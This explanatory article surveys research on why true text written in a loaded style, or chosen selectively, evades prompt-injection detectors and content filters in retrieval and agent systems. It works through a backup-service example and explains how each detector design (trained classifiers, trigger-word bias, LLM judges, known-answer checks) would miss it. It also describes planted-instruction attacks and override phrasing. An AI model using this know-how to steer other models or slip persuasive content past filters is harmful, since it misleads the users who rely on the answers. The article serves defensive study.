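# Why true text written to manipulate gets past content filters and prompt-injection detectors

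## What do input filters check, and what is stylistic manipulation of true text?

Language models now answer many questions using documents that outsiders wrote, such as vendors' pages for a shopping assistant or CVs for a recruiter's screening tool. Whoever writes such a document can try to influence the answer, so developers use input-side defences, which check or transform text before the model uses it. Most of these defences look for something recognisably wrong, such as a hidden command or a false statement.

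Stylistic manipulation steers the reader by changing a text's tone, confidence, signs of authority or emphasis while leaving the stated facts as they are. In selective truth, a related technique, the writer chooses or qualifies true statements so that together they mislead. Advertisers and politicians have long used both. Developers built input filters for language models to address a different problem, which comes from the way a model receives text.

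### One stream of text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, which are its context. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language-model systems, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, in which the developer sets the rules, $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is data such as web pages, uploaded files and tool output. The model receives all three as one sequence, and any token in it can in principle influence what the model does next. Ordinary programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a language-model system instead keeps everything in a single memory and marks the segments only with textual separators.

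Many outside documents enter that sequence through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a set-up in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a model to answer from. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, describe the usual procedure. An encoder $E$ turns each passage $d$ in a collection into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a question $q$ arrives, the system encodes it too and computes

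$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q)^T E(d)}{\|E(q)\|\,\|E(d)\|}$$

for the stored passages. It then pastes the few with the highest scores into the prompt beside the question. The score measures similarity to the question. Nothing in it measures accuracy or balance.

An agent is a system in which the model also takes actions, such as searching the web or sending email. In the loop Wang and colleagues describe, the agent receives the developer's and the user's prompts, retrieves documents if it has a RAG collection, and may reason about a plan. The model then generates a tool call, other software executes it, and the result goes back into the context for the next round. Each round can bring in more text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

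Security researchers first worried about commands in that text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate. The post traces the weakness to the way a model predicts the next token, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Whether a sentence is data or an instruction can also depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) considers a document with a sentence asking the reader to send a completed report to an address. That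 sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out what the document requests.

Vendors have responded by ranking whose instructions a model should follow. In the version that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from several companies' documents, the model trainer's hard rules rank highest, and retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs rank lowest, with no authority at all. But the ranking covers only instructions, and the model still has to use a web page as evidence, or there would be no point in fetching it. Chang and colleagues note that a system that blocks all influence from untrusted sources may lose information it needs for the task. Persuasive prose influences the model as part of this evidence, so vendors can't stop it by blocking the evidence altogether.

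Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, make the same distinction for police and laboratory work on seized devices, where the suspect may have written much of what the model reads. A suspect can alter the content of the evidence, which may mislead any reader, or plant an instruction, which only the model will follow. Current defences, they observe, are designed to isolate or detect instructions, so they miss a false claim that comes without one. Loaded but true text is even harder to catch, because it contains no false claim either.

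### Five families of defence

A content filter is a classifier that blocks text in listed harmful categories, such as violence or hate. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which appears in several of the studies, has 13 such categories and does not check for injected instructions. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on cleaning up retrieved documents, therefore treats Llama Guard 3's failure to flag disguised attacks as a category mismatch, not as the defeat of a detector.

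A prompt-injection detector is a classifier that decides whether a text contains instructions aimed at the model reading it. According to *Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026), developers calibrate these detectors overwhelmingly on stock attacks with explicit triggers, meaning surface signs such as a command, an override phrase or an odd string of characters.

Delimiters mark where the text begins and ends without changing it, so that the model can distinguish a fetched page from its developer's rules. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) describes two such techniques. Spotlighting wraps retrieved content in markers of its origin, and sandwiching repeats the original task after the content.

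Perplexity filters reject text that a language model assigns a very low probability, such as garbled strings. They are often paired with paraphrasing, which rewrites incoming text in neutral language before the model uses it.

Fact-checking, finally, compares the statements in a passage with a trusted reference such as Wikipedia.

A detector's miss rate is the share of manipulated texts that it passes as clean, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest texts that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model behind the detector gives the output the attacker wanted, but studies define success differently. Pai counted the trials in which another language model judged that an agent had followed the planted instruction. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) uses a "drift rate", the share of wrong verdicts among the trials in which the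 agent gave a verdict. Wu and Saxena measured how far an answer's stance moved along a numerical axis, which is not a success rate.

A high miss rate does not mean that an attack succeeds. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted comments falsely claimed that somebody had already audited the code. They consider false claims like this, which contain no command, largely invisible to current defences, but the comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

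### From open command to selected truth

Tests of these defences use very different texts, and a scale of five steps helps to keep the results apart.

One end of the range is the open command, an instruction to the model to drop its task and do something else. In Pai's example, a financial agent reads an earnings report that contains a planted command for the agent to disregard its instructions and recommend selling the stock.

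A disguised instruction is the attacker's demand phrased as ordinary professional prose, without command words. In Pai's second version, the planted sentence discusses operating expenses and margin risk, then presents selling as the recommendation that fits the firm's risk framework. It reads like analysis but still dictates the output, and Pai chose only incorrect outputs as targets. The rate at which filters miss such text therefore doesn't measure how often they miss true text.

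Some attacks make false claims without giving commands. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* replaces one, three or five of the ten passages an agent retrieves with malicious ones. Their style is formal with many citations, neutral like a newswire, or informal and hedged like a rumour. Because these passages are false, the results bear on how wording helps a false claim, and only indirectly on what wording does by itself.

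The fourth step is stylistic manipulation, which presents true facts in a loaded style. The fifth is selective truth, and the main example comes from Wu and Saxena. Their attacker picks an open question, such as whether a government should tighten carbon rules, and publishes passages that all favour one side. Because the system retrieves only a few passages, these can crowd out the other view. Wu and Saxena say that earlier attacks usually left a detectable sign (a false statement, a trigger phrase or a planted instruction) and that theirs leaves none. However, they describe the passages as "factually correct" in one place and only "factually plausible" in another, so some of the passages could be false.

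Stylistic manipulation and selective truth are the subject here. The other three steps serve as comparisons, and they matter because most of the published miss rates are for those steps.

The concern got its name from Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts hostile web content by the part of an agent it attacks:

- Content injection traps target perception. They hide commands in parts of a page that people do not see.
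- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, without overt commands.
- Cognitive state traps corrupt memory, learning or the document collection from which the agent retrieves.
- Behavioural control traps use explicit commands to make the agent act for the attacker.
- Systemic traps exploit the way many agents react to one another or to the same signal.
- Human-in-the-loop traps turn the agent against the person who supervises it.

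Only part of the semantic manipulation class concerns true text. Its first sub-type, biased phrasing and framing, closely matches stylistic manipulation. Franklin and colleagues' example is an attacker who fills a page with superlative but objective-sounding phrases such as "the industry-standard solution". The second sub-type wraps malicious instructions in an educational or hypothetical frame, so the text does contain an instruction. The third concerns stories about a model's personality that return to the model through retrieval and shape its behaviour. Planted false statements fall under cognitive state traps. Selective truth has no sub-type.

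Franklin and colleagues also state that semantic manipulation can evade filters built for overt adversarial prompts. That is a reasonable inference from the purpose of such filters, but the paper is a taxonomy and reports no test of it. The studies it cites under biased phrasing examine whether framing changes a model's output, not whether a filter would detect the framing.

### Two backup services

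A harmless example makes the difficulty easier to see. A user asks an assistant to recommend one of two online backup services. Both offer 2 terabytes of storage, AES-256 encryption, a daily backup and 30 days of old file versions, at the same price. The page for Service A lists these facts and stops. The page for Service B gives the same specifications and adds:

> Service B protects your files with industry-standard AES-256 encryption. Security experts agree that regular off-site backups are valuable, and Service B makes one every day.

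Each sentence is true and would still be true if it named Service A instead, so the extra wording gives no reason to prefer B. The example is close to selective truth, though, because Service A's page could also have mentioned the experts and the standard.

The design follows *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), which gave three commercial models lists of skincare products with identical specifications, then added persuasive copy to one product. When only the brand name differed, the models picked the one real brand over nine invented ones in all 670 valid trials, so a fair test needs two backup services whose names the model doesn't know. Position in the list also affected the ranking, so the order of the two pages should alternate. Chu and Hou's authority copy included fabricated clinical evidence, so it belongs with the false claims. The backup example leaves out fabricated evidence.

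The same two services can illustrate the whole scale:

| Kind of text | Version for the backup services | Instruction? | False claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open command | An order to the assistant to recommend B | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Disguised instruction | A consultant-style sentence concluding that the appropriate recommendation is B | Yes, without command words | Often |
| False claim | A security certificate that B does not hold | No | Yes |
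| Stylistic manipulation | The shared specifications in the language of experts and standards | No | No |
| Selective truth | A report of A's outage last year that omits an equally long one at B | No | No |

The stylistic version is a paragraph about encryption, so a content filter checking for violence, hate and similar material would find none. A prompt-injection detector would check for instructions to the model, but the paragraph is addressed to a customer and contains no request, not even to draw a particular conclusion. Delimiters would correctly label the page as outside data, and the assistant would then use it as data, as the user wanted.

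A perplexity filter would pass the paragraph, because it is ordinary marketing English. Paraphrasing is less clear-cut, because it changes the text without having to detect anything, and a rewrite in neutral language might tone the paragraph down. But a faithful rewrite would keep the references to experts and to an industry standard, because they are part of what the paragraph states. A fact-checker would confirm both the encryption standard and the advice on off-site backups.

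The imbalance shows only when somebody compares the two pages and asks why only one is praised. Chang and colleagues describe a similar gap when an attacker splits commands across several documents, because a defence that inspects each input separately may miss what the inputs do in combination. Even a filter that compared pages would have to tell manipulation from ordinary salesmanship, and Franklin and colleagues concede that traps are often indistinguishable from benign persuasive language. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens spotting well-developed injections to detecting a lie, but Service B's paragraph contains no lie. A filter strict enough to reject that paragraph would also reject many honest product pages, whose writers mention experts and standards because customers care about them.

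## Does wording alone change what a language model concludes?

Service B's paragraph would get past most filters, but it does harm only if the assistant then recommends Service B more often. Testing this requires keeping the facts fixed and changing only how the text presents them. Few experiments do this completely, because most ways of making a text sound more authoritative also add a claim.

### Marketing copy against a familiar brand

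Chu and Hou tested persuasive language directly in the skincare experiments behind the backup example. They had a model choose between a real brand with a neutral description and an invented rival with the same price, rating, review count and ingredients. They added marketing copy to the rival's description and recorded how often the model chose it, over 3,854 valid calls. Without the copy, the model chose the rival about 4% of the time.

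They tried five kinds of copy. Authority copy mentions experts or studies, and social proof mentions satisfied customers. The other three apply sales pressure: anchoring compares the product with dearer ones, scarcity warns that stock is short, and loss aversion warns of the damage that comes from going without. At moderate strength, the rival won this share of the trials:

| Model | Authority | Social proof | Anchoring | Scarcity | Loss aversion |
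|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 69% | 34% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 81% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| All three | 73.3% | 50.7% | 12.9% | 11.6% | 9.6% |

The copy added factual claims, although Chu and Hou present the result as an effect of language because the listed specifications stayed the same. The authority version cites a peer-reviewed clinical trial with 120 participants and a statistically significant result, and the social-proof version reports that 92% of users improved within four weeks. Chu and Hou invented this evidence to find the upper limit of the effect.

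A shopper who believed in the trial would have a good reason to choose the rival, so the 73.3% mostly measures how readily the models accept an unverified claim. The sales-pressure copy also added claims, such as production in batches of 500 units. But small batches are no evidence that a cream works, and two of the three models almost entirely ignored the copy.

A weaker version of the authority copy comes closer to testing wording alone. It mentions only input from dermatologists, with no trial, and the rival won between 11.7% and 15.0% of the time depending on the model, about three times the baseline. Even this version adds a vague claim, though. The strongest version names a university laboratory, a journal and an award. It raised the rival's share to 92.5% on GPT-4o-mini and 100% on Gemini, but on Claude the share fell from 55% to 8.8%. Claude also chose the rival less often, 21.2%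 of the time, when the copy combined authority with social proof, perhaps because the combination looked too good to be true. Chu and Hou treat the pattern across strengths as exploratory because they tested only three.

To put a size on the authority effect, they compared it with real product improvements. An earlier experiment had given the rival a steadily better rating, price or review count, which yields a curve $f_D$ from the size of the advantage to the rival's win rate. If a type of copy $b$ produces the win rate $\text{BR}_b$, its value in terms of the quality $D$ is

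$$\text{BSV}_D(b) = f_D^{-1}(\text{BR}_b).$$

Moderate authority copy had the same effect as an extra 0.17 of a rating star or a 15.3% discount. An effect this small could produce a 73.3% win rate because the models switched brands very easily. By interpolation, a rival with an advantage of 0.075 of a star would win half the time. The models used the known name as a tiebreaker, which anything resembling evidence of quality could replace. In a list of ten products, authority copy for one invented brand cut the real brand's share of recommendations from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands had such copy, the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%.

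### One statement in many phrasings

Linguists distinguish a proposition from the way a speaker expresses it, and several experiments apply that distinction to language models. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) paired each of 3,462 simple facts with a false alternative, such as London being the capital of France, and put every false statement into 19 types of phrasing. The types vary in grammatical form, the source the speaker gives, certainty and tone.

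The model read one such statement and then answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. Du and colleagues counted it as following the text only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood, and as following its memory only if it did the reverse. They left out facts that the model didn't know to begin with. With $N_C$ answers that followed the text and $N_M$ that followed memory, the context-following rate is

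$$\text{CFR} = \frac{N_C}{N_C + N_M}.$$

They then ranked the phrasings for each of 16 models and tested whether the average ranks differed from chance. Commands to remember the statement, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions, emotional appeals and the tone adults use with small children ranked significantly high. Counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, hedged statements and questions ranked significantly low.

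Part of this ranking reflects differences in meaning. A speaker who says that London *might* be the capital, or that a brother believes it is, has committed to less, so a careful listener would give the statement less weight. An appeal to authority adds a second false claim, that a reference work supports the first. The variations in tone are a better test of wording. Formal, emotional and child-directed phrasing helped, while informal, poetic, sarcastic and social-media phrasing did not differ significantly from chance. The ranks also show only the order of the effects, not their size. And because every statement was false, the test shows how phrasing helps a falsehood overcome what a model already knows, which an accurate product page does not have to do.

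Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, avoided the conflict with known facts by using short everyday scenes. A model read a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In a separate call, it estimated the probability again with one extra sentence, which human writers had composed to make the statement more or less likely. The extra sentence was neither true nor false outside the scene. Jhang introduced it either as something the reader had learned or as something that "someone said", and kept its content the same.

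The sentence's content affected the models' estimates more than its wording did. Across 15 set-ups, the sentence moved the estimate in the expected direction by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points on average when the reader had "learned" it. Presenting it as hearsay reduced that movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 set-ups, and Jhang established no effect in the other two. For gpt-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, the reduction was 5.4 points out of 25.3, or about a fifth. Hearsay also raised the share of that model's estimates that moved the wrong way from 9.2% to 11.7%. People rightly discount hearsay too, but Jhang has no human figures for how large the discount should be, so the experiment can't show whether the models discount hearsay too much.

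A source label can change an answer even when there is no prose at all. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) two tables about the same fictional person, building or product. The tables were identical except for one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which value was right. Schuster and colleagues first recorded the probability $P(A \mid C)$ that the model chose table A's value when neither table had a source. They then attached a source to each table, measured again, and took the difference:

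$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

A positive value means that the labels, on balance, shifted the model's choice towards table A. Each pair appeared in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. Eleven of the 13 models preferred tables attributed to government agencies or newspapers over those attributed to private individuals or social-media users. A larger circulation for a newspaper, or more followers for a user, also gave a table an advantage. The facts were fictional, so neither table could be true, and no claim about the subject accompanied the label.

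This is strong evidence that a sign of authority can change an answer by itself. Such a label is still information, because a civil registry is more likely than a stranger to have the correct date of birth. Using a label becomes manipulation when the writer cites an authority that has no bearing on the claim, as Service B's page does with its security experts.

Repetition adds even less content, but Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference for the more credible one. An older experiment in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) suggests that varied wording strengthens this effect. The researchers changed a name or number in the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct, then offered evidence for the altered answer. Several paraphrases of the same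 evidence persuaded the models more than verbatim repetition or extra detail did.

### Papers, blogs and posts

These tests use single sentences or tables. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whole documents on research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it in the style of a research paper, blog, news article or social-media post. They placed these documents among the agent's search results and counted the finished reports that endorsed the false conclusion, excluding those that only mentioned or refuted it.

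Without the documents, no report adopted the false conclusions. With them, average adoption across six combinations of agent software and model was 61.0% for the paper style, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news and 37.5% for posts. Adoption was highest for papers and lowest for posts in all six combinations. The institution's apparent prestige had a smaller effect, with adoption falling from 61.0% for high-authority institutions to 46.2% for low-authority ones.

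All the documents were misleading, so the comparison concerns presentation, not truth. It doesn't isolate presentation perfectly, because the language model wrote each version separately, with only the conclusion and the kind of institution kept the same. A paper-style document has more room than a post for methods, samples and results, so some of the 23.5-point gap may come from additional invented evidence. Style also doesn't explain the whole effect, since the false conclusion appeared in more than a third of the reports even with posts, the least persuasive format.

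### The evidence that style matters little

An earlier experiment reached almost the opposite conclusion. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and asked for a one-word answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of such contests in which the model took its side:

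$$\text{WR}(p_{\text{yes}}, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}}, p, q) = \text{yes}]\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer to the question $q$, and $\mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}$ is the set of paragraphs on the other side. Wan and colleagues did not check which paragraphs were accurate, and both sides had some support on many of the questions.

They then had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs. Some edits added scientific references, technical language, a more objective tone or more information, all of which people associate with credibility. As a control, they added a polite closing line that should have no effect. Compared with the control, the credibility edits made no difference or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the paragraph to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when the only change was an opening line naming the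 question.

These results are evidence against the idea that formal prose and references will sway any model. They don't show that wording is harmless, because the opening line changed the answers even though it added no facts about aspartame or anything else. Wan and colleagues call this an effect of relevance, but a manipulator could use such a line as easily as a tone of authority.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, object that Wan and colleagues did not phrase their questions neutrally, and that models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The objection has limited force here because Wan and colleagues used the same question for each edited paragraph and its original. A strongly slanted question could still influence the answer so much that style made little difference. The models' age is a bigger limitation. Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4, the first Claude Instant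 and three open models from 2023, while the experiments that found effects of authority and presentation mostly used later models.

Research on generative engine optimisation (GEO) seems to contradict Wan and colleagues directly. GEO is the practice of rewriting web pages so that AI search tools feature them more. According to Triedman and Shmatikov, the original GEO paper, by Aggarwal and colleagues, found that statistics and quotations are highly effective at raising a source's rank in these tools. Chu and Hou put the gain in visibility at up to 40%. They also cite a 2025 test by Bagga and colleagues, which extended the method to online shopping and used more than 7,000 queries.

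However, Wan and colleagues point out that the GEO researchers counted how much of a page's text appeared in a long answer, whereas their own experiment recorded which side the answer took. An assistant can quote a page at length and still disagree with it. Adding statistics or quotations to a page also usually adds claims. An experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025), cited by Chu and Hou, tested wording more cleanly by replacing words with synonyms, which add no claims. This shifted the probability of a brand recommendation by up to 78%, though the typical shift may be much smaller.

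A page has to be retrieved before its wording can persuade the model. In a small retrieval test, Chu and Hou found that authority copy raised a product's similarity to the user's query by only 0.003. The copy had nearly all its effect after retrieval, when the model compared the retrieved products.

### Style or stance?

Researchers disagree about why style sometimes changes what a language model concludes. Style may have an independent effect, so that an official label or formal prose makes any claim more persuasive. Or it may work only by shifting the stance a text conveys, in which case a change of tone that left the stance alone would have no effect. Wu and Saxena's epistemic bias injection uses one-sided passages and so relies on stance.

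Wan and colleagues' edits support the stance explanation. Their paragraphs argued for "yes" in both tones, and changing the tone did not make them more convincing to models, but adding one sentence that made the stance obvious did. Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment shows how much stance can influence a model without any special style. They gave models neutrally phrased questions on 107 contested issues, along with different mixtures of human-written arguments for and against from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. The arguments came with citations, but the experiment did not test their accuracy.

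Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. Given only arguments in favour, it supported removal every time, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B took a negative view of the US Affordable Care Act in every trial when given only arguments against the law. Adding one argument for the law reduced that to 6.7% of trials. Selective truth works in the same way, since choosing which arguments to give the model was enough to produce these swings without rewriting any of them.

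The best evidence that wording alone can change a model's conclusion comes from Schuster and colleagues' tables, which contain no argument or tone and differ only in the label and one value. The evidence that the tone of prose has this effect is weaker. Du and colleagues found that formal phrasing ranked high, but they used false trivia and models of at most 30 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect on stronger models but did not hold the details of the documents constant.

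Signs of authority probably work independently of stance, but a separate effect of tone remains unproven. Tone and stance are hard to separate in ordinary prose. Calling a product "the industry-standard solution", for example, changes the tone and also praises the product. A decisive experiment would have readers rate how strongly accurate passages favour one side, then vary the tone among passages with equal ratings. If tone works through stance, developers could check whether the retrieved passages are one-sided and worry less about their prose, but if tone has its own effect, even a balanced set of passages could mislead a model.

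### Where the effects are large and where they disappear

Wording affects a model's conclusion most when nothing else settles the question. Chu and Hou's products had identical specifications, and Schuster and colleagues' tables described people and things that no model could know about. When quality did vary, the listed rating, price and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in Chu and Hou's rankings, and the brand name explained only 1.2%. Prior knowledge also limits the effect of wording. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept to its own answer on almost half of a set of common factual questions, despite evidence to the contrary, because its memory of them was strong. Triedman and Shmatikov tested five models on all 107 issues, and each model had some issues on which even one-sided arguments did not change its position. A choice between two unfamiliar backup services at the same price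 is much closer to the cases where nothing else settles the question.

Research agents are more likely to adopt a false conclusion when they encounter misleading documents late. When Zhu and colleagues introduced the documents before the research began, 40.5% of the reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they introduced them just before the agent wrote its report. Later searches can displace a persuasive document only if the agent reads the document before it finishes searching.

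Larger models are still susceptible to some cues. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the bigger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer false statements overall than the smaller ones, but the instruction-tuned Qwen models accepted many at every size. Among the Gemma models, the gaps between types of phrasing tended to widen with size. Jhang found no clear effect of hearsay in two set-ups, one using a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the other a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Google's Gemini Deep Research was sensitive to the prestige of the institution, adopting 54% of the false conclusions from high-authority sources and 8% of those from low-authority ones.

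Some cues had little effect on any system. A document's position in the search results changed adoption by less than two percentage points on average in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. In Schuster and colleagues' tables, a person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak influence.

Developers can't find out which cues sway a model by asking it. Wan and colleagues had models rate how convincing each paragraph was, and the ratings had little relation to which paragraphs' conclusions the models adopted. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the stated preference significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

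## Why do injection detectors and content filters find nothing to flag?

Developers who can't predict which cues will sway a model may still hope to stop loaded text before the model uses it. The tools for this are mostly prompt-injection detectors and content filters, which come in five main designs. Nobody has run them on the two invented backup pages, but each design is specific enough to predict how it would handle Service B's paragraph about security experts and industry standards.

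### Classifiers trained on known attacks

A common design is a small language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to separate attacks from harmless text. The classifier receives only the text and gives it a score for each label. The system blocks the text if the attack score is above a threshold.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* labels a string of text as benign or malicious. It handles 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split a long web page into segments. The model card for the larger of the two current models, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines "malicious" narrowly, as text that explicitly attempts to override instructions the language model has already received. The label doesn't depend on whether the text is harmful or the attack is likely to work.

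The first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, also had an "injection" label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped the label because the objective proved "too broad to be useful". The sample text for it is a polite request that the assistant recommend one product over all others. Service B's owner wants the same outcome, but the paragraph on the page contains no such request. Even the polite request might count as benign under the second version's definition, because it doesn't try to cancel any earlier instruction.

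Service B's paragraph should therefore get a low score. Prompt Guard 2 was trained on harmless web text, ordinary prompts, and known attacks, and the paragraph resembles the web text. Meta reports that, with a new training objective, the model reliably gives its highest scores to prompts similar to known attacks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the new version caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks in a private test, compared with 21.2% for the old one. Jailbreaks are instructions meant to override a model's safety training, so the improvement is in detecting commands, not persuasive descriptions.

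### The trouble with the word "ignore"

Classifiers of this kind can also learn a shortcut. If most attacks in the training data contain "ignore", the classifier may treat the word itself as evidence of an attack. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They compared how often each word appears in known attacks and in ordinary prompts. For a word $w$, they computed

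$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w),$$

where $R_b$ is the word's frequency rank in the harmless texts and $R_m$ its rank in the malicious ones. The most frequent word has rank 1, so a large positive difference marks a word that is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113 trigger words. The same model then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand.

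They ran several detectors on NotInject, on other harmless text and on known attacks, which contain instructions:

| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
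| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The three detectors that caught over 90% of the attacks flagged nearly every sentence in NotInject, a set of harmless sentences that contain trigger words. They also flagged about two thirds or more of the other harmless text, so trigger words can't be their only problem. It is clearer that the ProtectAI detector relies on trigger words, because it passed most ordinary text but only a little over half of NotInject. When Li and Liu gave it a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, its attention weights were concentrated on "ignore".

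The researchers got better evidence by retraining their own classifier, InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard). They fed an early version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Much of the over-flagging therefore came from individual words, and the classifier didn't need to rely on them to catch attacks.

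Newer models are less prone to the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite guard model flagged 1.8% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged no NotInject sentences.

For the backup services, this shortcut could lead a detector to flag the wrong page. Suppose Service A's plain list of facts ends by saying that customers can cancel at any time. Li and Liu name "cancel" as one of the everyday words that set off existing detectors, so a classifier with this bias would be more likely to flag A's neutral page than B's loaded one. The first Prompt Guard might well flag both, but it flags so much harmless text that this would not be evidence of manipulation.

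A classifier can avoid some of these mistakes if it also gets the user's question. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read the question and the retrieved text together, write brief reasoning, and label the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. The sign of an attack is instruction-like text that doesn't fit the question. For instance, an order to delete earlier output belongs in a disk-utility manual but not in a news story. Rai tested 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one setting and an attack in the other. Rai's model labelled both halves correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's classifier, which gets only the text.

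The extra information wouldn't count against Service B, because the user asked about backup services and the paragraph describes one.

### A language model told what to look for

Developers can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the detector. They define prompt injection in the prompt, often with a few sample attacks, and ask whether the text that follows is an injection. They use the model's answer as both the signal and the decision.

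Li and Liu tried this with GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time. It caught 79.1% of the attacks and let through 86.7% of the NotInject sentences. Those results were about as good as those of their purpose-built classifier, but GPT-4o took nearly 8 seconds per text, while the classifier took 15 milliseconds. Llama-2-chat, a weaker model, caught only 31.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 39% of ordinary harmless text.

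A capable model has learned a lot about advertising and could probably identify that Service B's page relies on borrowed authority. But the detector prompts it only to decide whether the paragraph contains instructions aimed at an AI system, and the correct answer is no. If the prompt includes sample attacks and they are all commands, the model is more likely to answer no, because the paragraph resembles none of them. A developer could change the question to cover manipulation, but the result would be a different kind of detector.

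### The secret key that comes back

Known-answer detection turns a language model's weakness for injected commands into a test for them. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, describe the procedure:

1. The detector chooses a random string, the secret key, which the attacker doesn't know.
2. It writes an instruction such as "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text" and adds the text under test.
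3. It sends both to a language model, which need not be the one that serves the user.
4. It searches the model's output for the key. If the key is missing, it marks the text as contaminated.

The input is thus the text with the detector's own instruction in front, and the signal is the presence of the key. If $x$ is the text, $k$ the key, $s_k$ the instruction to repeat it, $g$ the language model and $\|$ the joining of two strings, the decision rule is

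$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \text{clean} & \text{if } g(s_k \,\|\, x) \text{ contains } k, \\ \text{contaminated} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The test works because language models tend to follow commands they find in a text. If a page contains a command to print a web address, the model may print the address and leave out the key. A missing key therefore suggests that the text contained a command that overrode the detector's.

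Suppose the key is 7F3K and the text is Service B's page. The model receives an instruction to repeat 7F3K, followed by sentences about encryption, security experts and daily backups. The page contains no requests for output, so repeating the key is the model's only task, and it prints 7F3K. The detector finds the key in the output and passes the page as clean.

Known-answer detection checks whether a model repeats a four-character key when the page is included in its input. The model would return the key however persuasive the page was, because wording that favours service B has no bearing on how to repeat four characters, and the test doesn't involve comparing services. The wording can affect the output later, when the assistant receives the same page with a request to choose between A and B.

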